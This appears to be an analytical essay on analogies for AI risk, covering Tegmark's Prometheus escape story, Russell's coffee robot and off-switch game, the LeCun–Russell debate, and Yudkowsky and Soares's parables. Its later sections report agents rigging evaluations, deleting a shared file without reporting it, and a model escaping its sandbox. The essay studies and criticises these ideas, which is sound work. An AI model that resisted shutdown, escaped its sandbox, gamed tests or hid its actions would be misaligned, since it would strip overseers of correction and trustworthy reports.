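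Tegmark uses an analogy to explain why Prometheus would want to get out. Suppose a disease has killed everyone over five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. You could explain to them what to do, but this would be frustratingly slow, and you could help them much better from outside.

This is a better comparison than Bostrom's owl in one respect, because the prisoner means the children no harm. Tegmark uses it to argue that Prometheus, like the prisoner, could do a big job better free than locked up, which is an instance of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Good intentions would therefore not be enough to keep Prometheus in its box, since the prisoner has them and still has reason to escape. The weak point is that the prisoner enters the cell already caring about what happens outside it, while Prometheus, as the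 prelude describes it, answers questions and draws up plans but never shows any sign of wanting anything for itself. The analogy works only if such a system would come to care about the results of its advice, and it gives no reason to think that would happen.

Tegmark ends his chapter on the escape cautiously, saying that it is "wise to be humble at this stage", although Impett's review in New Left Review has him insisting that Prometheus would be bound to escape sooner or later. He also spends much of the chapter on futures that look nothing like the Omega story, with slower progress, several competing powers, or human minds copied into computers. The next chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes, from "Libertarian Utopia" to "Self-Destruction". In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, Tegmark said that leading AI researchers "totally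 disagree" about when superhuman AI will arrive, if ever, and what would happen then.

### What the plot needs

The takeover depends on several assumptions:

- Takeoff is fast. Prometheus goes from below human level to far above it at programming AI within five hours, and at most other things within weeks. In Bostrom's terms, it passes the crossover on the first day.
- It needs little hardware. One room of computers is enough for the redesigns, and about $1 million a day of rented computing covers the first film.
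- The secret holds for years, even though thousands of people work for the Omegas' companies and rivals have every reason to investigate.
- Nobody else is close. No other team builds anything similar before the Omegas have won.
- General skill comes first and particular skills follow easily. Once Prometheus is good at designing AI, it can learn film-making, physics or politics from material that is already available, without special data for each.

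The prelude also assumes that Pandora's Box and the other precautions work, an assumption Tegmark drops when he lets Prometheus escape. The plot requires all of these assumptions to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them.

The Omegas build Prometheus because they are convinced that someone less idealistic would otherwise do it first. If such rivals exist, it is odd that none catches up during the years it takes to form a world government. Tegmark's explanation has to be speed. A team that improves its AI in hours could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, so the assumption that no rival catches up depends largely on the assumption of a fast takeoff.

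In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Robin Hanson (2017) objected that Tegmark hardly argues for any of this. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) Hanson expected a 350-page book to include a detailed case that future AI will differ so much from past AI, from most other technology and from human intelligence. He collected the passages that came closest to one and found them thin.

Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the human brain, because evolution could only use designs that assemble, repair and reproduce themselves. On the number of winners, he points out that better transport and communication have let people coordinate over ever larger distances, and he expects this to continue. He doubts that several superintelligences could keep a stable balance of power, since they might merge or one might strike first. He also says that a team with a fast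 takeoff could win before anyone had time to copy its technology.

Hanson accepted the last point but replied that it "says little about how likely" such a takeoff is. A slow trend toward coordination over thousands of years hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world. The nearest precedent he could find was when humans gained the abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and they then took roughly a million years to become dominant. He was also sceptical that general skill comes first. Human students mostly learn particular skills, and struggle to apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. An AI that first became generally clever and then learned any trade would have to be far better than people at applying what it had learned to new problems.

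Tegmark gives a reason to take the story seriously even if it is unlikely. He says that people learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but that a sufficiently powerful technology could do too much damage in a single accident. This is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, but it doesn't show that one is likely, and Tegmark himself says that he has seen "fairly steady progress" in AI for a long time.

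Hanson is right that Tegmark makes a thin case for a fast takeoff with a single winner. Collier makes nearly the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who devote whole chapters to what a superintelligence would want and very little space to how it would come about. But Tegmark acknowledges "a major controversy" over both the fast takeoff and the single winner, so Hanson's objection counts most against reading the prelude as a prediction.

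### Forecast, warning, utopia or science fiction

Some reviewers did treat the book as a prediction. Publishers Weekly's review of *Life 3.0* (2017) called it "an engrossing forecast", and Kirkus Reviews classed it with prophecies, which it said "have a dreadful record". Bloodworth (2018), in UnHerd, found most of the projections plausible because Tegmark explains the steps that might lead to them. That is a good reason to think a future possible, but Bloodworth also said the book set out the "likely trajectory" of human affairs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more careful in *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, a *Guardian* review reprinted by Gulf News, and praised Tegmark for not pushing any one prediction.

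Other readers saw the prelude as good news. John Wyatt (2020), in Tech Human's *Life 3.0*, described it as a "fictional and highly positive scenario". He also wrote that the team launches Prometheus onto the internet, which is what the Omegas take most care to avoid. Without the confinement, it is hard to see why they worry so much, or why the later version in which Prometheus escapes is so different. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) mocked the prelude's cheerfulness, calling the world the Omegas create a bureaucrat's idea of a better place. The physicist Brian Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, thought the opening read like a screenplay and called the whole book a cautionary tale.

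The prelude supports each of these readings. It describes an improvement in most people's lives and a complete loss of their power to govern themselves, and Tegmark doesn't tell readers how to weigh the two. His fourth chapter is much darker, but anyone who read the story only in Nautilus saw just the version in which the team stays in charge.

Several critics dismissed the book as fiction. In *Life 3.0 by Max Tegmark*, a post on a science fiction forum, a reader called CTRandall said it presented speculation as science and warned others not to be "deceived by the catchy opening", but still found interest in its account of how a superintelligence might first emerge. Frank Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, complained more precisely that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his futures, which makes the exercise "seem divorced from reality". Rose understood that the purpose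 was to get people to decide what they want, but to decide, readers also need some idea of which futures are likely.

The story's effect also depends on when it is read. In *Reading response*, written for a university course in spring 2024, a student said the story would have seemed "just a tale" ten years earlier but was now a little scary.

### The Omega story and AI in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the assumption that nobody else is close looked wrong. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first that month (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and OpenAI's just behind it (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Johnson, who reviewed Tegmark's book in May, describes companies trying to outdo each other while China competes with the United States. Real developers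 have so far behaved as the Omegas feared their rivals would, but no single team has taken a lead that the others can't close.

The story's assumption of secrecy has held up only a little better. Companies do keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, including the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI disclosed that incident itself, and the company's existence and aims were never secret. Developers need customers, investors and enormous buildings, so they cannot easily pass for harmless dreamers.

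The buildings are also a problem for the assumption about hardware. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, or roughly $600 million a day. Not all of that is for AI, but it is far more than the Omegas spend on their first film, which takes less than $1 million of computing. Tegmark has them build large data centres later in order to expand, but Prometheus is already superhuman at its main task by Friday afternoon, before those are built.

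The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Tegmark was right to make programming the skill that matters most, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. So far this has not produced anything like the rapid self-improvement of the Omegas' Friday. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

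A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, unless a great deal changed in a few weeks or he was using the term for any help that AI gives its developers.

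Figures from OpenAI suggest that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, has been falling faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This is the best evidence here for Tegmark's side, but the figures cover one company's models on one kind of text, and they do not show how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The acceleration also took place over months, whereas Prometheus in the prelude completes a redesign roughly every hour.

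Tegmark's assumption about general skill has held up best. In his story, Prometheus learns from a stored copy of much of the web and then takes on one kind of work after another. Developers now train general models on huge amounts of text before adapting them to particular jobs. Hanson was right that this takes a great deal of data and hardware. Current models became general by training on more text than any person could read, rather than by first developing an abstract intelligence, and their developers then gave them a lot of further training on particular skills such as programming.

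The Omegas' caution now looks the least realistic part of the story. OpenAI has begun to train its frontier models without an internet connection, as the Omegas do, but only after a research model gained access it was not supposed to have. The Omegas also give up the $10 billion they had expected to earn soon from games, because they will not let a game that Prometheus wrote run on a stranger's computer. Real companies sell AI agents that write and run programs on their customers' computers.

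## How do Russell's analogies support his argument?

Russell tells hardly any story in *Human Compatible*, whereas Tegmark needs a long plot to put the world in the hands of a machine's owners. Russell relies on four short comparisons, each supporting a different step of one argument. He argues that people cannot state exactly what they want (King Midas), and that a machine pursuing what they did state has a reason to stop them from correcting it (the coffee robot). If the machine is also more capable than people, their future depends on it (the gorillas). They should therefore start work on the problem before it arrives (the alien email).

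Russell argues against the *standard model* of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He calls this "simply bad engineering" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book. In a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he accepted some of the blame because the first three editions of his textbook taught the standard model.

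### Four comparisons

Midas asks a god to make everything he touches turn to gold. The god grants the wish literally, so the king's food and drink turn to gold, and in later versions so does his daughter. Russell thinks a machine with a fixed objective would follow instructions just as literally, and sacrifice whatever people forgot to mention. In his own modern version, an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. Talking to the Future of Life Institute, he asked how Midas would want a robot to reply to such an order. Presumably Midas would want it to ask whether "everything" included his food.

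Bostrom had already used gorillas to show how a less capable species comes to depend on a more capable one. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" and adds that, about ten million years ago, the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. He asks how gorillas feel about this. This history brings the comparison closer to AI, because people would also be creating the thing that overtakes them, although on purpose.

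Russell similarly uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could then say that people are smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

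The alien email, with its out-of-office reply, grew out of an article Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek for The Independent in 2014. In the article, the aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells them to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on. Both versions take the arrival for granted.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. He also asked whether people who saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to act. The asteroid is more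 certain than superintelligence, since astronomers could calculate its path. But Russell's advice, like Scronkfinkle's, is to start early, and it doesn't depend on knowing the date.

Russell uses the coffee robot to answer people who say that anyone can just switch off a dangerous machine. In a 2016 article, he complained that they talk as if superintelligent machines were too stupid to think of that possibility. His best-known reply is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even if it doesn't fear death, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on if it can foresee that nobody will get any coffee once it is switched off. Almost any other task would give it the same reason, so the joke illustrates part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

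Russell gave the claim a mathematical form during a 2019 Facebook argument, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a decision problem in which the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. If the chance is 1%, for example, the robot delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 when it leaves the person alone and with certainty when it presses the button first.

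The neuroscientist Tony Zador asked why attacking people would be the best plan when they might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% risk that someone else would stop the robot, its chance of success would fall to 0.95, and it would do better to leave the button alone. Russell answered that the problem he had defined included no retaliation, so his solution to it was correct. He was right, and his example refutes the claim that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody gave it a survival instinct. But we can't tell from one problem that Russell designed how often real machines would have a good reason to resist.

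### The off-switch game

Russell had already worked on the more useful question of what kind of robot would let people switch it off. In 2015, Yudkowsky, Soares and two colleagues had tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, instead describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human but which is uncertain what that is.

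The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act immediately, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which by convention has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

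| Robot's choice | If the action is good (probability 0.6) | If the action is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human's decision | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human stops the action whenever it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch working, which is the expected harm that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). It does so because it aims for the best outcome for the human, who knows something it doesn't, and not out of obedience.

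In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the average over what the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that if the human never makes a mistake, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

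This result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. If the robot treated shutdown as random, like a lightning strike, waiting could never be better than acting. With a 30% chance of shutdown, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −10 and changes only the robot's confidence. In the last column, the human is as likely to misjudge a good action as a bad one.

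| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for an informed human | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human. If it also believes the human is infallible, it expects the same result from waiting and acting, so it has no preference between them. If it believes the human might make a mistake, it prefers to act.

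A less confident robot can tolerate some human mistakes. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5 in the original example, well above the 2 from acting immediately. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is also worth 2, so it has no advantage. With these payoffs, the robot defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

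Sometimes people would want a robot to override them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give its passenger an off switch. But the rule depends on the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is 99% sure that a terrible plan is good will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than one time in a hundred.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

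Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people don't overrule it at random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

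A robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers shouldn't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that as uncertainty grows, the robot's usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for applying the idea to a very capable system. They also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

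The model's largest assumption is that the robot already has the goal of doing what is best for the human. The model shows why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to build one. It is still much better than the coffee joke, because readers can see which assumptions produce the result and change them one at a time. Hofstadter wanted readers to turn the knobs on thought experiments in this way.

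### Do Midas and the gorillas pass the test?

The Midas analogy compares a king whose wish comes true to a person who gives a powerful machine a fixed objective. In both cases, the result satisfies the stated wish but ruins things the person cares about and did not mention. Russell expects this of machines because an optimiser will often push anything outside its objective to an extreme if this helps it score better on that objective. For example, no list of human values includes the colour of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but Russell bets that many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

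Russell also gives the real example of social media companies, which set their algorithms to maximise clicks. He thinks the algorithms learned to manipulate users' preferences, with disastrous effects on democracy. The size of that effect is debatable, but few people would now defend clicks as a measure of what users want.

In Ovid's version of the story, the god lets Midas undo his wish by washing in a river. People who set a bad objective can usually change it too, so the Midas analogy alone supports only the modest conclusion that badly chosen objectives do damage. To argue that the damage could be catastrophic, Russell also needs the coffee robot, which explains why a capable machine might stop people from changing its objective.

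In Russell's gorilla analogy, people control what happens to gorillas because they are better at planning, making tools and working together, and a machine that was better still at these things could gain the same kind of control over people. Gorillas have lost much of their forest to people who wanted timber or farmland and had nothing against gorillas. The most obvious difference between the two cases, that natural selection made humans competitive while engineers will make the machine, therefore matters less than it seems.

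The comparison therefore gives good support to the claim that people could come to depend on machines, but much less to the claim that this would end in extinction. Gorillas still exist, and some people work hard to protect them. How a more capable machine would treat people depends on its goals, which we can't infer from the gorillas' situation.

### A drive to dominate

Pinker objected that such comparisons confuse intelligence with dominance. He said the two go together in humans because humans evolved by competing for mates and scarce resources, but a machine designed for another goal need not seek power. Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same point in the article "Don't fear the Terminator", writing that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

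Russell agrees that intelligence brings no such drive. He told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker who considered a will to dominate the problem. He worries instead about the coffee robot's reason for staying on. Pinker called that reasoning fallacious and gave two counterexamples. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings to defend the colony.

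Neither example weakens Russell's argument much. The phone makes no plans. The bee gives up its life because its death serves the colony, so its survival, like the coffee robot's, is only a means to something else. But the examples do show that "any goal whatsoever", a phrase Russell once used, is too strong. The argument applies only to a machine that can plan and has a goal it can serve better by staying on.

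Pinker made a stronger objection when he said that Russell's comparisons with chimpanzees, and with American generals who outpaced the Iraqis in the first Gulf War, rest on the assumption that smarter systems will compete with us. Someone who hears about the gorillas before the coffee robot may well picture a rival species with ambitions of its own.

LeCun accepted that a robot could have a reason to protect itself, but thought this would matter only if its designers were fools. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he made five points:

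- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when problems appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power.

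He added that people don't refuse to build cars because a car without brakes would be deadly. They install brakes.

Russell found the idea of the second machine "frankly terrifying". He answered the claim that competent people would not choose a bad objective with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell said it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. Facebook's system wasn't super-smart, but it reached billions of people, and clever engineers had still given it the wrong goal. LeCun saw this as unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and taken measures to correct them.

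The example supports both of them, because it shows that capable people do give powerful systems bad objectives and that they can replace those objectives afterwards. LeCun eventually suggested that he and Russell agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could change. Summarising the argument, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

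One of LeCun's replies is out of date. He said in 2019 that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. In 2026, an OpenAI model did something very similar when it spent an hour finding its way around a sandbox.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later critique, doubted that the debate had significantly changed anyone's mind. Russell is less alarmed than his comparisons suggest. He told Pinker he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He compares himself to a nuclear engineer who points out how a reactor design could fail so that someone will change it.

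### Would a truly intelligent machine know what we meant?

The computer scientist Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, objects to another of Russell's examples, in which a superintelligent climate-control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell finds it incoherent to imagine a machine that has more general wisdom than any human but lacks common sense.

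Mitchell argues that human intelligence is an integrated system, and that its emotions, desires and even biases may be part of what makes it general. If so, nobody will be able to "insert" a goal into a generally intelligent machine. Its goals will develop with the rest of its mind as it learns from human society, and its common sense and values will restrain how it pursues them. She admits that she cannot prove this.

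Pinker called the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require designers foolish enough to give a machine one goal and control of the planet without testing it, and a supposedly intelligent machine foolish enough to ignore every side effect. He said that even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also quoted Russell's own remark that engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. In his view, avoiding such blunders is likewise part of what building AI means.

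Russell called the difference between one goal and many "a complete red herring". Several goals together still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the question is whether that ranking matches what people want. An objective with a thousand terms, he said, has probably left out a million more. He also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic fault, and simulating everything a powerful machine might do in the world would be far harder.

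The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand perfectly well, but this will not change what it does if its objective does not count that trouble as bad. He offers the analogy that becoming a better driver does not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

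This is a good answer to Brooks and to Pinker, who accepts that intelligence and goals are logically separate. It is less effective against Mitchell, because Russell assumes a machine of the standard kind, whose objective is separate from its understanding, and she doubts that a generally intelligent machine could be built that way. Collier's observation that language models pick up human values from human writing gives Mitchell some support, but it doesn't show that those values reliably govern what the models do, which researchers can now test.

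### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Many people take the Midas story to mean that machines are too literal. On this reading, a machine that understood ordinary speech would be safe, and current models have largely solved the problem. Russell explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* that someone who asks a colleague to fetch coffee doesn't mean "at all costs", and a current language model can explain this just as well.

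The god in Ovid's story understands what Midas's wish will do, is sorry that he did not ask for something better, and grants it anyway. Midas suffers because the god doesn't act on this understanding. Clearer instructions help when a machine misunderstands what it is asked to do, but a machine that understands an instruction and doesn't follow it needs different motives.

AI agents now show something like the second failure when they cheat on tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, called *reward hacking*, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini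 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The range from under 1% to more than 60% suggests developers can do a lot about the problem, as LeCun expected.

These figures don't show why an agent cheated, and some agents may have misjudged what the task allowed. Experiments that forbid cheating help to separate misunderstanding from deliberate cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The large drop suggests that some of the cheating came from unclear instructions or a weak preference for the shortcut. The remaining 8.5% is harder to attribute to misunderstanding.

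*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a student project, gave four models a sorting task that was sometimes impossible. The agents often rigged the evaluation even when the instructions prohibited it, and often acknowledged that their approach was dishonest. These agents, at least, seem to have understood the rule they were breaking.

Other results are less clear. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. But when researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They may not have recognised the rule, or may have recognised it without admitting the breach. AISI says that by "cheating" it does not necessarily mean an intention to deceive.

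None of these agents threatened anyone's life, and cheating on a test is very different from resisting shutdown. But one of Gray Swan's examples, which Faisal describes, looks like a very small version of the Midas story. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A robot from the off-switch game, unsure whether anyone still needed the file, would have asked before deleting it.

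## What do the parables of Yudkowsky and Soares argue?

Yudkowsky and Soares give their comparisons characters and dialogue, while Russell usually makes his in a sentence or two. Barnett and colleagues, who dislike the habit, counted roughly 800 words of conversation between two aliens in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same chapter has at least 1,400 more words about Galvanic, an invented company that trains an AI named Mink.

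These are the main stories and comparisons, leaving aside the long tale of an AI named Sable in the middle of the book:

| Chapter | Story or comparison | Claim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two aliens watch human evolution and guess wrongly what humans will want | A mind may not want what its training selected for |
| 4 | Galvanic trains Mink | The same can happen to an AI company |
| 5 | Bird-like aliens prize nests with certain numbers of stones | Values can be arbitrary and still sincere, and an AI probably won't share ours |
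| 6 | Aztecs face weapons they have never heard of | People can predict a defeat without predicting how it will happen |
| 10 | Engineers work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security | Some problems leave little room for mistakes |
| 11 | Alchemists try to make gold | Plans fail in a field that has no working theory |

The book's online supplement lists questions that each chapter answers, and these make the purpose of the stories fairly clear. One question in *Resources for Chapter 4* is why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting something else. *Resources for Chapter 5* includes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help everyone flourish. *Resources for Chapter 6* includes the question of how an AI could beat humanity in a fight.

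### Stones and pebbles

The aliens in the fifth chapter care deeply about the number of stones in their nests. As I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* retells the story, the correct numbers include 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. These are primes, but the aliens don't think of them mathematically. A correct number feels right to them, much as "2 + 2 = 4" feels right to people, and they see a nest with the wrong number as a moral tragedy.

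Yudkowsky had published a similar story in 2008. The Pebblesorters of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* believe that the only good reason to eat, mate or work is to build correct heaps of pebbles. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, and they disagree about the large ones. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared that 91 was correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which both sides found persuasive. Readers can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, which rules out both 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103).

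The Pebblesorters are now about to build a self-improving AI. A few sceptics, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might prefer heaps of 8, but most Pebblesorters find this absurd because cleverer creatures have always built better heaps. Fish build none, and the Pebblesorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, manage heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9. The majority conclude that a mind that thought 8 was correct would be too dim to be a threat. They also reason that even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, it would eventually have noticed the mistake and rewritten its own goal, so they go ahead at full speed.

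Readers can easily see that the AI has no reason to share the species' passion for prime heaps, and may wonder uneasily whether people make the same mistake when they expect a superintelligence to discover kindness. But the story does not refute that expectation. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can answer that kindness is one of them and the primeness of heaps is not. Yudkowsky assumed otherwise from the start by inventing a species whose deepest value strikes everyone else as pointless. Even so, the existence of moral truths would not be enough to make an AI safe. One reader who commented on the story thought that morality might have an objective basis, but had never believed that every mind would be able to find it.

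Another reader's better objection was that a superintelligence would quickly see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they had never noticed it themselves. If they asked for "correct" heaps, it would know not to make one of 8. People could therefore pass on values they cannot define, as long as they could talk to the machine. Language models have turned out to fit this description well, since they can use words like "fair" and "cruel" sensibly although nobody gave them a definition. But like the god who granted Midas's wish, the machine might understand and not care. The Pebblesorters do nothing to make their AI care, because their plan is to throw algorithms together at random until some kind of intelligence emerges.

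In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the stones to make a claim about probability. In the passage after the parable, quoted in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, they write that most alien species would probably not choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones, because "there are a lot of other directions one could steer". They call this an easy prediction, like predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. They argue that an AI with strange purposes would not happen to make sure that people flourish, just as people do not happen to make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones.

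Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to resent having to defend this. They respond to several hopes, for example that an AI might trade with people or keep them as pets, but she points out that all of their answers were available in 2008.

The lottery comparison also leaves out the considerable effort developers put into influencing what their AI values. A lottery ticket usually loses because its buyer can't influence the draw. If training can instill the right values, the number of possible values matters much less. The parable about the two aliens addresses whether training can do this.

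### The evolution analogy

The two aliens observe the Earth from above and try to predict what humans will want, but they get it wrong. Natural selection favours reproduction, so an obvious guess is that it will produce creatures who want to reproduce and care about everything else only as a means to that.

Yudkowsky described such creatures in an early essay on the site Read the Sequences. They would have sex only in order to have children, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for them. Women past the menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became ill enough to be a burden, and would then kill themselves. He called this an obvious improvement from the point of view of an imaginary Evolution Fairy. Real people are nothing like it, and the analogy with AI starts from the reason:

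1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, through a creature's own offspring and those of its relatives. Biologists call this measure *inclusive genetic fitness*.
2. It never gave people the goal of maximising that measure, which nobody had heard of until modern times. It gave them a taste for sugar, a desire for sex and a love of their children. For most of human history, these tended to produce more descendants.
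3. Technology then separated the desires from the result. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the energy, and contraception allows sex without children.
4. People who learn all this do not feel that they have been making a mistake. They understand what natural selection favoured and carry on using contraception.
5. AI training also favours whatever behaviour scores well. It may leave an AI with desires that merely went together with high scores during training.
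6. An AI that becomes much more capable will find new ways to satisfy those desires, and its makers may get as little of what they wanted as natural selection "gets" from a diet drink.

The fifth step extends the argument from biology to machines. Suppose a company rewards an AI for true answers, and its graders correctly judge every answer in the training set. An AI whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to please graders will give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the company can't tell from training which one it has. The two will behave differently only later, when someone prefers a false answer.

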